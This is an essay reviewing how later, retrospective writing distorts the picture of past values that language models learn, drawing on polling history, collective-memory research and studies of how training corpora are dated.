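# Retrospective distortion in text corpora and what language models learn about past human values

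## The problem of learning about the past from what was written later

Retrospective distortion is error about an earlier period that comes from relying on later accounts that differ from what people thought at the time. Historians have long worried about it, and the same concern now applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn about the past almost entirely from text, much of it written by people who already knew how things had turned out.

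No poll recorded what Americans in 1900 thought about married women who worked for pay. *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, a short history by the polling company Gallup, reports that 72% of Americans in 1936 were against a wife taking a job in business or industry when she had "a husband capable of supporting her". That is among the oldest poll results available. To learn what people thought in 1900, a reader has to rely on other kinds of writing, and the answer depends a good deal on when that writing was done.

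A woman keeping a diary in 1900 might mention a neighbour who takes in sewing and a cousin who gave up teaching when she married. She offers no opinion on working wives in general, since nobody has asked her for one, and she doesn't know what will happen later. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) observe in *TIMECAPSULE* that a diarist cannot know what the morning's breakfast will turn out to mean for world politics. A historian writing in 1970 knows about the rules of the 1930s that shut wives out of jobs, the war factories, and the women's movement then under way, and will tend to look in 1900 for whatever led to them. Someone posting on the web in 2020 takes a wife's right to a job for granted, and may well treat 1900 as a bad time from which everything improved.

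Those three texts are invented, but real ones differ in much the same way. In 1923 the New York Times Magazine interviewed 50 working wives for a feature that Sunday Magazine's *Working Wives of Nowadays* reproduces in part. The feature describes the wife at work as "efficient and unashamed" and concludes that a woman can manage a household and a career if she chooses. Erin Blakemore's article for History.com instead describes the 1930s, when laws and policies against employing married women multiplied and even Frances Perkins, soon to be Secretary of Labor, regarded working wives with suspicion. Both accounts can be accurate and still give readers quite different ideas of what people thought in the early twentieth century.

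Contemporaneous text is written during the period it describes or expresses, like the diary or the 1923 feature. Retrospective text is written after the period it describes, and includes histories, memoirs, encyclopedia articles, historical fiction and commentary. The same book can be both. A 1970 history of working wives is retrospective about 1900 and contemporaneous about 1970, and its choice of subject is decent evidence of what interested people in 1970.

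Retrospective text can be more accurate than records made at the time. Nobel Prize's *History helps us understand gender differences in the labour market* (2023) puts the share of married American women in paid work at the start of the twentieth century at about 5%, and gives reason to doubt the official records of the period. Censuses often listed a married woman's occupation simply as "wife", even if she worked on the family farm or produced textiles at home. Some ninety years later, Claudia Goldin, the economic historian who won the 2023 prize in economics, used time-use surveys, industrial statistics and censuses to correct the record, and found that the employment rate of married women in the late 1890s was almost three times what the censuses had registered.

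Later research can also correct a famous earlier account. Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) helped establish the image of the mid-century American woman as a housewife. Kleinberg and Ritchie (2015) examined employment statistics and found that this image fitted the white upper- and upper-middle-class women Friedan concentrated on, but that rising numbers of other women, from all backgrounds, were already in paid work by 1960.

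Goldin's correction concerns what wives did, but the question here is what people thought, and the faulty census may be good evidence of that. An official who wrote "wife" for a woman who ran a dairy unintentionally recorded a view about whose work counted. Replacing the old entries with Goldin's better numbers would give a more accurate picture of the 1890s economy but might remove evidence of the period's attitudes.

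### How a language model learns from text

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, divides the training that follows into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text, the training corpus, through the model. At each point the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word), and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

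Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model needs some representation of Barack Obama to predict accurately how one of his speeches continues, and some representation of the people arguing to continue a forum thread. They call these simulated characters personas. By the same reasoning, a model needs some representation of the letter-writer to continue a letter to the editor from 1900. To continue a 2015 blog post about 1900, it needs a representation of the blogger, including the blogger's beliefs about 1900.

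Pretraining treats the two documents alike. It trains the model to predict how a sentence continues, without checking whether the model is right about 1900. If most sentences about 1900 come from later writers, the best prediction is usually what later writers tend to write. The model benefits when those writers are well informed, as Goldin was, but when they share a mistake, training rewards the model for predicting it.

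In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. They adjust the model's parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines one of the many personas that pretraining produced, though they are unsure how complete that account is. In one result they discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training on the old names apparently led the model to adopt a broader nineteenth-century persona.

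Ordinary post-training pushes in the opposite direction. People living now decide which replies count as thoughtful and which as harmful, so one would expect present-day values to influence the Assistant more than they influence the base model.

### Three ways of getting a period wrong

Modernising error makes past people too similar to present ones. For example, a model writing as a wife in 1900 has her complain about the gender pay gap. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had present-day models answer questions as a writer in 1914 might. Depending on the model, as many as 20% of the answers contained disclaimers that revealed hindsight, along the lines of "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

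Caricature is the opposite error. It makes past people seem too different from us by exaggerating a few well-known contrasts, such as by portraying everyone in 1900 as scandalised by a wife who earns wages. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) warns that asking a model for a "Victorian" view will produce stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do in 2026. Gallup polls from the 1930s support this point. In 1936, more than a quarter of Americans did not say they disapproved of wives working, and in 1937, 66% favoured women serving on juries.

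Smoothing makes change look steadier and more one-directional than it was. Goldin's research shows that women's participation in the American labour force followed a U-shaped curve, falling as industry grew in the nineteenth century and rising again in the twentieth. Rules against employing wives peaked in the 1930s and the years just after. A smoothed account would instead show approval of working wives rising a little every decade from 1900 to today.

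Opinion also seems to have changed abruptly. SSRIC, a teaching resource for social scientists, cites a 1938 survey in which 75% of registered voters disapproved of a wife earning money if her husband could support her. Four years later, with the country at war, 60% of Americans said that wives should be employed in war industries, according to the encyclopedia article *Women in the Early to Mid-20th Century (1900-1960)*. The questions differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the change in opinion. George Gallup suspected that scarce jobs during the Depression had held approval down in 1936. But opinion sometimes does change smoothly. Disapproval fell from 34% in 1972 to 24% in 1982 and 19% in 1994, and a model that fitted a straight line to those years would do no harm.

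One answer can combine these errors. The most common mixture is Victorian diction with modern assumptions, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian call "costume drama", a phrase they borrow from critics of historical fiction. Even specialists can find it hard to tell which way an answer errs. The expert readers whom Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens recruited asked, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

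Weather is easier to check than values, so it makes a useful comparison. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six present-day models passages about the weather from German archives, dated between 1500 and 2000, and asked them to rate the temperature on a seven-point scale that climate historians use. Measured against the historians' ratings, every model's errors shifted towards warmth in later passages, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Creanga and Dinu suspect that modern knowledge of a warming world was overriding the evidence in the passages. The drift hardly changed when they deleted explicit dates and retested four of the models, which they take as support for this explanation.

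The explanation for the measured drift is an inference, and a slightly shaky one, because the old spelling stayed in and could still have revealed the period. The effect is also small, with the year accounting for between 1% and 5% of the variation in the errors. There is no independent index of that kind for attitudes to working wives in 1900, so the cause of an error is harder to establish.

### Errors with other causes

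Survival bias can make a model wrong about 1900 independently of hindsight. Only some people wrote, and only some of what they wrote has survived, so the bias would remain even if the whole corpus dated from 1900.

Models can also be out of date about the present. Creanga and Dinu cite Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that language models often answer as though the year were earlier than the end of their training data. Adding newer text should help with that, but it would not reduce retrospective distortion and might make it worse, since newer text includes more retrospective accounts of the past.

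Retrospective distortion is different from ignorance. In the years before the First World War, doctors often explained beriberi as a fungal disease, but it is now known to be a nutritional deficiency. A model that can't produce either explanation lacks information, while a model that gives the nutritional explanation when writing as a typical physician of 1905 has the information but puts it in the wrong decade. Training on more text of any date might fix the ignorance, but the misdating could persist even with much more text.

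### Knowledge, voice and the model's own values

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what Americans in 1936 thought about working wives, then asks it to answer as one of those Americans, and finally asks whether it is all right for a married woman to take a job. The first request tests whether the model knows what people valued in that period, the second tests whether it can answer as someone from that period would, and the third shows which values the model itself expresses. A good answer to one request is weak evidence about how the model will answer the others.

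Models can know more about a period than they manage to use when writing in its voice. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues took low-scoring answers that models had written in a period voice and gave them back to the same models as options in a multiple-choice test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could typically tell that their own earlier answers were weak. Underwood and colleagues connect this to a wider complaint about tests of cultural knowledge, which is that a model can learn the stereotypes outsiders use to identify a group without learning to reason or talk as a member would.

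The model's own values are a separate matter. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences. The 1936 Gallup question became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband earns enough for them both, with the verdict left blank. In 94 of 300 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. When the researchers restricted it to a positive or a negative verdict, it disagreed with Talkie, a model pretrained only on text from before 1930, on ten of the twelve items.

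The researchers deliberately picked contested topics, so that ratio does not measure how different 1930 was from now. It also does not show that GPT-5.5 is mistaken about 1930, since nobody asked the model about that year.

### Why the remembered past affects the present

People describe the values of their own time largely by contrast with the past, so a wrong picture of the past can distort their judgement of the present. In one experiment, Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States and Britain how much people today, and people a hundred years ago, valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On average, participants thought people valued these things more a century ago, which fits earlier findings of an "illusion of moral decline".

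Half of them then talked with Talkie and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Afterwards, their average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, their rating of people today did not change, and they no longer perceived a decline. Those who did the same exercise with GPT-5.5 still perceived about as much decline as before.

So participants reversed their judgment about moral change without learning anything new about the present. It is less clear whether their new picture of the past was more accurate. They knew they were talking to a historical model, and they tended to ask it about women, race and homosexuality, the subjects on which 1930 differs most visibly from today. Some may have replaced an idealized picture of the past with one that exaggerated its faults.

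People tend to exaggerate how different political attitudes were in the past, even without a language model's influence. In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni describes a study with Jason Dana in which 943 Americans estimated how the public had answered 51 poll questions in earlier and later years. They overestimated the change on 57% of the questions and got its direction wrong on 20%. A follow-up suggested that people made these errors because they relied on a stereotype of a very conservative past and exaggerated how much more liberal opinion had become. They also slightly underestimated how liberal opinion is now.

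Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed these data along with two similar studies and judged people's estimates more favourably. Average estimates of change correlated with real change at about 0.7, and 70% of those who guessed a direction guessed correctly. The two readings are compatible, since people can have a fair sense of which attitudes changed, and in which direction, while believing that past attitudes differed more from today's than they did. The same people write much of what is on the web, so a model that learns from their writing could plausibly pick up both the sound sense of direction and the exaggerated view of the past. However, there is little direct evidence tracing a particular error in a model to this kind of writing.

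## How societies revise their memory of past values

People writing today know the attitudes of 1900 only through grandparents, teachers, books and monuments, and at every step someone chose what to pass on. Sociologists call the result collective memory, the shared picture of the past that a group maintains and revises. They have argued for about a century over how freely a group can revise it. If a group can do so very freely, a later account of past values may reveal little beyond its author's own values.

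### Memory as reconstruction

The argument goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, whose first book on the subject appeared in 1925. *On Collective Memory*, an English selection from his work, begins with a story about a girl of nine or ten who turned up in the woods near Châlons in 1731. She could not remember her childhood, though pictures of seals and sugar cane seemed to move her. Halbwachs did not vouch for the story, but he used it to illustrate that people remember with the help of those around them, so a child who loses her family, her language and every familiar place also loses most of her memories.

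Halbwachs concluded that the past is "reconstructed on the basis of the present", and that each society rebuilds it to suit the ideas of the time. One of his examples is an adult who reopens a favourite childhood book and finds it altered, with some episodes missing and others apparently new. The text hasn't changed, but the reader now notices things that a child could not. In *The Collective Memory*, Halbwachs treated written history as separate from collective memory, taking over once the living tradition has died out.

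The Egyptologist Jan Assmann thought that groups treat old texts, rituals and monuments as their own. Assmann and Czaplicka (1995), in *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, divide collective memory into two kinds. Communicative memory lives in everyday conversation. It has no specialists and reaches back 80 years, or 100 at most, a limit that moves forward as people die. A society maintains cultural memory deliberately, through ceremonies, schools and trained people such as priests and scholars. Cultural memory centres on fixed past events, which remain its focus however long ago they happened.

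In 2026, communicative memory reaches back to somewhere between 1926 and 1946. A few very old people can still describe the rules against employing married women in the 1930s, but nobody can describe 1900 from experience. Assmann (2008), in *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, cites the anthropologist Jan Vansina, who found that oral societies in Africa said a lot about recent times and the origin of the world, but very little about the period between. Vansina called this the "floating gap". Assmann finds the same gap in literate societies, except that what people know of the time before it is dates from schoolbooks and monuments instead of origin myths.

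Assmann and Czaplicka also distinguish the archive, meaning everything that has survived, from the part of it that a given period takes up and interprets. A diary from 1900 in a county record office belongs to the archive. It affects what people believe about 1900 only once somebody writes about it, and that writer will have present-day reasons for choosing it.

### How quickly attention fades

For *Generations and Collective Memories*, Schuman and Scott (1989) asked a national sample of American adults which national or world events or changes of the past 50 years seemed especially important to them, and why. People of different ages named different events, mostly from their own adolescence and early adulthood. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* combines nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010 with surveys in China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Lithuania and Russia, and largely supports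 this pattern. In *Generations and Collective Memory*, Corning and Schuman report exceptions as well as clear cases such as the Kennedy assassination, which stands out for Americans born in the 1950s.

Which events memoirists treat as turning points depends partly on when they were born. When a generation dies, the people who cared most about its turning points are gone, and those events are remembered only if someone has put them into books, school lessons or public holidays.

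Cristian Candia and colleagues turned this handover into a mathematical model in 2019. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) summarises their data, which covered citations of papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and Wikipedia biographies. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) spells out the model. Total attention at time $t$ is $S(t) = u(t) + v(t)$, where $u$ is communicative memory and $v$ is cultural memory. People forget the first at rate $p$ and the second at a slower rate $q$, while a flow at rate $r$ carries some things from the first into the second. If everything starts in communicative memory, with total attention $N$, the solution is

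$$S(t) = \frac{N}{p+r-q}\left[(p-q)e^{-(p+r)t} + re^{-qt}\right]$$

The first term falls quickly and the second falls slowly. With invented yearly rates of $p = 0.20$, $r = 0.05$ and $q = 0.01$, about 18% of the original attention remains after 20 years, and nearly all of it is in cultural memory. Candia and colleagues estimated that biographies stay in communicative memory for 20 to 30 years and music for less than six years.

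The drop after a death is much faster. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averages 2,362 records of how often public figures were mentioned in the 400 days after their deaths. It models the communicative part of these mentions as a power law, $at^{-b}$, and the cultural part as a constant. The exponent $b$ was 1.34 for the news and 1.54 for Twitter. The communicative part fell below the cultural part after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter, and within about five weeks it made up only a quarter of the total.

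Encyclopedias also favour recent and local events. In 2017 Anna Samoilenko and colleagues compared which years Wikipedia articles discuss in the histories of all United Nations member states, across 30 language editions. The articles focused heavily on recent events and gave European countries disproportionate space. The timelines differed between languages, though agreement was fairly high on average. People's memories have a similar slant. In a Pew Research Center survey from about 1999, three-quarters of Americans remembered the moment they heard that the Gulf War had begun, but only about four in ten remembered hearing of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which happened less than two years before the war.

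These studies measure how much attention people receive. A person's share of attention can stay steady for decades while public opinion of that person reverses, and the decay curves would not show the reversal.

### What later writers could and could not do with Washington and Lincoln

In *Social Change and Collective Memory*, the American sociologist Barry Schwartz (1991) compared portrayals of George Washington before and after the American Civil War, using biographies, newspapers, magazines, speeches and paintings. Until 1865, writers praised Washington as a remote and flawless gentleman. After the war, many writers found this image dull or cold, and a friendlier one gradually appeared alongside it. The friendlier Washington had roughed it on the frontier, liked cards and dirty jokes, and peeped through doors to watch children play. In 1876, a Savannah newspaper marked his birthday with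 an article entirely about his love life. A 1919 painting by J. L. G. Ferris shows him at a blacksmith's forge, wearing his slave's apron and doing the slave's work. Writers kept assuring the public that he had been kind to his slaves and had wanted slavery abolished.

This looks like strong support for Halbwachs, and for the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that people construe every past "from the standpoint of the new problems of today". As Americans became more democratic, they wanted a more democratic founder and recast Washington as one. Schwartz accepts this but thinks Mead and Halbwachs overlooked how the earliest accounts of a person limit what later generations can make of them. Washington's contemporaries had already recorded his frontier years, his awkwardness in public and his politeness to ordinary people, so later writers could emphasize these details without inventing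 them. The older, aristocratic image also kept its defenders. Genteel critics of industrial America used it to shame politicians and tycoons, and each side objected when the other went too far. In the 1920s, when business was very powerful, some authors tried to present Washington as a great businessman, but the idea never became popular.

I expect that limit to constrain people more if they read the early accounts, and the evidence on Abraham Lincoln fits this.

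In 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether Washington or Lincoln was the greater man, and why. Schwartz and Schuman (2005), in *History, Commemoration, and Belief*, put the same questions to employed Americans in 2001. Among those who chose Lincoln in 1945, 26% called him a common man or people's president and another 23% admired him as self-made. By 2001 those shares had fallen to 4% and 3%. The share who cited freeing the slaves or saving the Union rose from 26% to 42%, with emancipation alone accounting for 31 of the 42 points. Gallup had combined these two reasons in 1945, so the exact rise for emancipation is unknown, but it was at least 5 points.

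Schwartz and Schuman also read 40 high-school textbooks published between 1920 and 2000. Before the mid-1960s, textbook authors described emancipation as a means of winning the war. Later authors gave it at least as much weight as preserving the Union. The public's view had changed more than the textbooks had. In a 1999 survey, 46% of respondents mentioned emancipation when explaining what they thought of Lincoln, and 7% mentioned saving the Union. About one in ten credited him with something like the modern ideal of racial equality ("He tried to ban racism"). Schwartz and Schuman find weak evidence that he held such an ideal and a good deal of evidence that he did not.

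Lincoln did issue the Emancipation Proclamation, so most of this change came from selecting among true facts. Such selection can still mislead badly. A reader who saw only the 2001 answers would not guess that half of Lincoln's admirers in 1945 liked him mainly for his humble origins or his rise from them.

Later admirers also tend to assume that everyone always felt as they do. Schwartz (1991), in *Iconography and Collective Memory*, quotes Henry Cabot Lodge complaining in 1909 of the myth that Lincoln's contemporaries had recognised his greatness as clearly as people did in 1909. No opinion polls from the 1860s exist to settle the point, but pollsters did ask Americans about Martin Luther King Jr. during his lifetime.

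### Martin Luther King Jr. in the polls

Gallup asked Americans four times in the 1960s to rate Martin Luther King Jr. on a scale from −5 to +5. Gallup's *Martin Luther King Jr* reports that 41% rated him positively and 37% negatively in 1963, followed by splits of 43% to 39% in 1964, 45% to 45% in 1965, and 32% to 63% in 1966. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Whether King's Dream Has Been Realized* (2011) gives the 1966 positive figure as 33%. It also reports the next reading on that scale, from August 2011, when 94% of 1,319 adults surveyed rated King positively.

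The national figures don't show how much opinion differed by race. According to Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023), 92% of Black Americans and 35% of White Americans had a favourable opinion of King in May 1963. Over the next three years, as more White Americans learned who King was, the share with an unfavourable view rose from 41% to 69%. By 2011, 100% of Black Americans and 93% of White Americans viewed him favourably. In Pew's 2023 survey, 81% of Americans said King had had a positive impact on the country and 3% said a negative one. Pew was asking a different question, so the difference between this 81% and the 94% of Americans who viewed him favourably in 2011 doesn't show a decline.

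In 1966, Martin Luther King Jr.'s detractors outnumbered his supporters among Americans by nearly two to one. He was on Gallup's annual list of the ten most admired men in 1964 and 1965 but not in 1966 or 1967, and the segregationist George Wallace made the 1967 list. Someone who knew King only from recent tributes would probably imagine that most Americans in 1966 supported him and that segregationists were a loud minority.

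Later texts can also lead readers to the opposite mistake of overestimating King's unpopularity, which articles for the January holiday now often emphasize. Zócalo Public Square's *Why Martin Luther King Had a 75 Percent Disapproval Rating* takes its headline from a Harris poll of early 1968, and CNN (2022) concludes that civil rights struggles are often unpopular in their own time. Both are right about the late 1960s. But a reader who applied those numbers to the whole decade would overlook the years when opinion was about evenly divided, and would almost entirely overlook the views of Black Americans.

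A reader who had only the first and last Gallup results and joined them with a straight line would conclude that King's rating rose by about 1.1 points a year and stood at 44% in 1966. That estimate is 11 points too high, and the line shows his popularity rising when it was falling steeply.

These ratings are an imperfect guide to values. Gallup thinks King's low standing in 1966 probably reflected his opposition to the Vietnam War, which most Americans then favoured, and public resistance to further civil rights and economic laws. Some people may have disliked his views on the war while supporting desegregation. By 2011, King was a national symbol with a memorial in Washington, and he was no longer taking positions on current disputes.

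Generational turnover explains only part of the change. Madison365's *Americans see Martin Luther King Jr. as a hero now* reports that 41% of one generation of Americans viewed King favourably in 1966, and 89% did in 2011, when they were 65 and over. Many of them must have changed their minds. It would be useful to know how many remembered their earlier view.

### Misremembering one's own opinions

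In 1986, Gregory Markus checked people's memories of their past political views against what they had said at the time. He used a panel of American parents and their grown children whom researchers had interviewed in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982, participants gave their current positions on several political issues and tried to recall their 1973 positions. On the whole, their recollections were closer to their current views than to their 1973 answers.

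People also revise their memories of how they voted. *Does ticket splitting decrease the accuracy* (Schoen, 2011) reviews panel studies from several democracies in which many respondents, when asked how they had voted, named the party they preferred when surveyed. Researchers who rely on such answers therefore overestimate how stable voting was.

Some of this mismatch may not be faulty memory. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to certain survey questions vary almost at random from one interview to the next. Someone who never had a settled view has none to remember, and will fall back on whatever comes to mind that day. This helps explain the mismatch, but it doesn't make recollections more reliable for historians. A memoir or an oral history interview carries the authority of an eyewitness, but its account of the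 witness's own former attitudes may partly be a report of present ones.

Memory of other people's morals seems to err in a different direction. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and have believed this for at least 70 years. It also examined surveys that had asked people, year after year, about the morality of those around them at the time. These ratings stayed about level, though they should have fallen if people had really been getting worse.

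Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the sense of decline by two known tendencies. People hear mostly bad news about strangers in the present, and bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the present seems grim and the past pleasant. If so, the sense of decline should weaken when people judge those they know well or compare periods before their own birth, and they found that it does in both cases. Participants in Yakura and colleagues' study lost the same illusion after talking with a model trained on old text.

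Stable ratings don't prove that behaviour stayed the same. If people behaved worse but also expected less of each other, their ratings might not change. The surveys do rule out a decline that people noticed as it happened, which is the kind most respondents seem to have in mind.

People who exaggerate how conservative the past was can also think it was kinder. The two beliefs concern different things, and many people hold both about the 1950s.

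### The flat Earth that medieval scholars did not believe in

Later writers sometimes attribute to people in the past a belief that hardly any of them held. Medieval scholars knew the Earth was round, yet many people have learned that educated Europeans of the time thought it was flat until Columbus proved them wrong. The English monk Bede described the Earth as a globe in the eighth century, and *On the Sphere*, a thirteenth-century textbook by Johannes de Sacrobosco, taught the same to university students for hundreds of years. The experts who doubted Columbus correctly objected that Asia was much farther from Spain than he thought.

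In *Inventing the Flat Earth* (1991), the historian Jeffrey Burton Russell traced the myth of medieval belief in a flat Earth mostly to the nineteenth century. Washington Irving's 1828 life of Columbus mixed research with fiction and included a scene in which churchmen at Salamanca confront the explorer with scripture. In 1834 the French scholar Antoine-Jean Letronne portrayed belief in a flat Earth as widespread among early Christian authorities. John William Draper in 1874 and Andrew Dickson White in 1896 then worked the story into popular histories of a war between science and religion, and textbook authors copied it.

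The myth that medieval people believed in a flat Earth had a small basis in fact. Two early Christian writers, Lactantius and Cosmas Indicopleustes, did reject a round Earth. Later authors presented them as typical, although medieval scholars had mostly ignored or dismissed their cosmology. The myth is about astronomy, but it also gave readers the impression that medieval people valued scripture over evidence.

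Historians who went back to the medieval texts corrected the error during the twentieth century, and encyclopedias now generally describe it as a myth. The correction is also retrospective text, written even longer after the Middle Ages than Irving's biography was. The older books remain in libraries and online, alongside the ones that refute them.

### Which error to expect

Admiration tends to make past values seem more modern than they were. People who want a past figure as an ally stress what they have in common, as when they portray Washington as democratic or Lincoln as a champion of civil rights, and they assume that earlier people admired the figure too. Misremembered attitudes have the same effect, because people who forget that they changed sides describe their past selves as already holding their present views.

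People are more likely to caricature the past when they use it as a contrast. Draper and White needed churchmen to be ignorant, and someone complaining about rudeness today needs people to have been more polite in the past. Both exaggerate how much past people differed from us, whether they make them look worse or better.

People can smooth over past changes in opinion without a motive. As attention fades, readers forget the years between well-known events and assume a steady trend across them. The 1966 collapse in Martin Luther King's poll ratings, for example, is easy to forget because it came between the "I Have a Dream" speech and the memorial. In surveys about past votes, the data itself is smoothed, because people who switched parties and forgot about it are not counted as switchers.

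The theories do little to predict which error will dominate in a particular case, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. A reader who averaged the view that everyone admired King with the view that hardly anyone did would come close to his actual rating in 1965 without knowing anything about that year.

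## How much of a training corpus was written after the period it describes

A single training corpus can contain Washington Irving's life of Columbus, articles that debunk it, and surviving medieval works on astronomy. A model's picture of medieval belief probably depends a good deal on how much of each the corpus contains. This is hard to measure because few corpora record when each document was written.

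### Four dates for one novel

A web document can have four dates: when someone wrote it, when someone put it online, when a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collected it, and the period it describes. For example, George Eliot published *Middlemarch* in 1871 and 1872 and set it about forty years earlier, in the run-up to the Reform Act of 1832. A volunteer might have posted the novel online in 2005, and a crawler might have copied the page in 2019.

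If a copy of George Eliot's *Middlemarch* was posted online in 2005 and crawled in 2019, sorting the corpus by crawl date counts it as writing from 2019, and sorting by posting date counts it as writing from 2005. Both methods undercount Victorian prose. Sorting by subject would place the novel in 1830 with letters and newspapers from that year, although Eliot was a child then and wrote with forty years of hindsight. Only the date of writing shows that the novel is contemporaneous text for the 1870s and retrospective text for the 1830s.

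Some pages contain text written at different times. If a volunteer put a Victorian book about 1830 online and added an introduction in 2005, the page mixes a Victorian's view of 1830 with a modern reader's view of the Victorians. The corpus usually doesn't mark where one ends and the other begins.

### Estimates of how old the text is

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, made an early estimate of when the text in C4 was written. C4 contains 365 million English documents from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The researchers randomly sampled a million web addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, which has preserved web pages since 1996, first indexed each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019.

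The Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes reached a page many months after it appeared. A bigger problem is that the Archive began in 1996, so no page can get an earlier date, and the invented *Middlemarch* page would count as writing from 2005 at the earliest. C4 does contain older writing, since its largest source is Google's patent site, which includes machine transcriptions of paper patents. The 92% therefore measures how new the pages were. The text on most of them is probably about as new, because people write most web pages for the web, but we can't tell from the figure how much Victorian or medieval text the rest contain.

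Two years later, *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora. Most recorded only when a document was collected, so the researchers took samples of 10,000 documents from these and used the Internet Archive date if it was earlier. RedPajama and OSCAR consisted mainly of documents from the five years before September 2023, while the others had more from the early 2010s and before. The researchers noticed an appreciable share of pre-internet writing only in S2ORC and peS2o, two collections of academic papers that were also the only corpora with reliable creation dates. Some of this difference may therefore come from record-keeping, because old text in the other corpora would have looked new.

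The Archive date can also make text look too old, since an address may stay the same while people rewrite the page, as they do on Wikipedia. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then searched training corpora for near-copies and matched each one to the version it most resembled. Crawls from 2023 held versions going back to 2016. RedPajama included a full copy of Wikipedia from early 2023, yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in it matched versions from before that year. A model trained on RedPajama predicted the wording of mid-2019 versions best.

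Most of the older versions came from RedPajama's Common Crawl text, where standard deduplication software had left many exact and near duplicates. This matters less for past values than it might seem, because an article about 1966 is retrospective whether its wording dates from 2016 or 2023. But after editors correct an article, copies of the old account can still outnumber copies of the new one in a corpus.

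Those three studies describe corpora that are now several years old. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three newer ones, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, whose Common Crawl text runs from 2013 to as late as 2025. It sorts documents by the year they were crawled. In all three, the text drifted steadily away from that of 2013 in vocabulary, grammar, topic and meaning. Documents also became longer and more repetitive, as measured by how much software could compress them.

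Some of this drift comes from the crawler. In 2017 Common Crawl began following links outward from the million most popular sites, and the number of websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Topics also shifted more sharply that year than in any other. Much of that shift came from a change in which sites the crawler visited, so a reader who took crawl years for dates of writing would mistake it for a sudden change in what people wrote about.

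Thomas and colleagues also trained small models on text from single years and tested them on the other years. The models did best on text from nearby years, and did worse on later text than on earlier text. This is a reason to favour recent crawls when building a model for present-day use, and the researchers suggest that developers could sample older data less often while keeping some of it. It is hard to predict how this would affect the share of contemporaneous text, because a Victorian novel crawled in 2025 would count as more recent than a blog post about the Victorians crawled in 2014.

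Even the newest of these analyses can't show what fraction of a corpus was written before 1950. Presumably web text is overwhelmingly recent and most of what it contains about 1900 is therefore retrospective, but nobody seems to have counted.

### The supply of older text

Web crawls contain little old writing, even though plenty of it exists. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, a total of 242 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Elazar and colleagues counted about a trillion in RedPajama. The two counts use different definitions of a token, but one university's older books evidently amount to a sizeable fraction of a large web corpus.

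About 60% of the Harvard collection is dated between 1820 and 1920, and more than a third is dated between 1880 and 1910. Nearly another third has no usable date. If the books from 1820 to 1920 are of average length, they contain roughly 150 billion tokens, in many languages.

Newspapers add voices that a research library's books tend to lack. Boston Public Library has released a dataset that includes letters to the editor "by residents from all walks of life". According to *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026), it contains 1.47 million pages from 1795 to 1930, or more than 16 billion tokens. But *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a review of how scholars trace ideas through digitised texts, lists uneven digitisation, missing genres and sparse early periods among the persistent problems. The corpus described in *A Language Model from 1913*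 (2026) nominally starts in 1700 but is concentrated between 1800 and 1900.

Some of these old books are themselves retrospective about earlier periods, as Draper's and White's were about the Middle Ages.

### What keeps contemporaneous text out

Copyright causes the largest gap. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text assembled in late 2024. At that time, American books were safely out of copyright only if they had been published before 1929, a cutoff that moves forward a year each January. For the decades after the cutoff, much of the usable text came from officials: American court decisions, federal documents, patents, and House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards.

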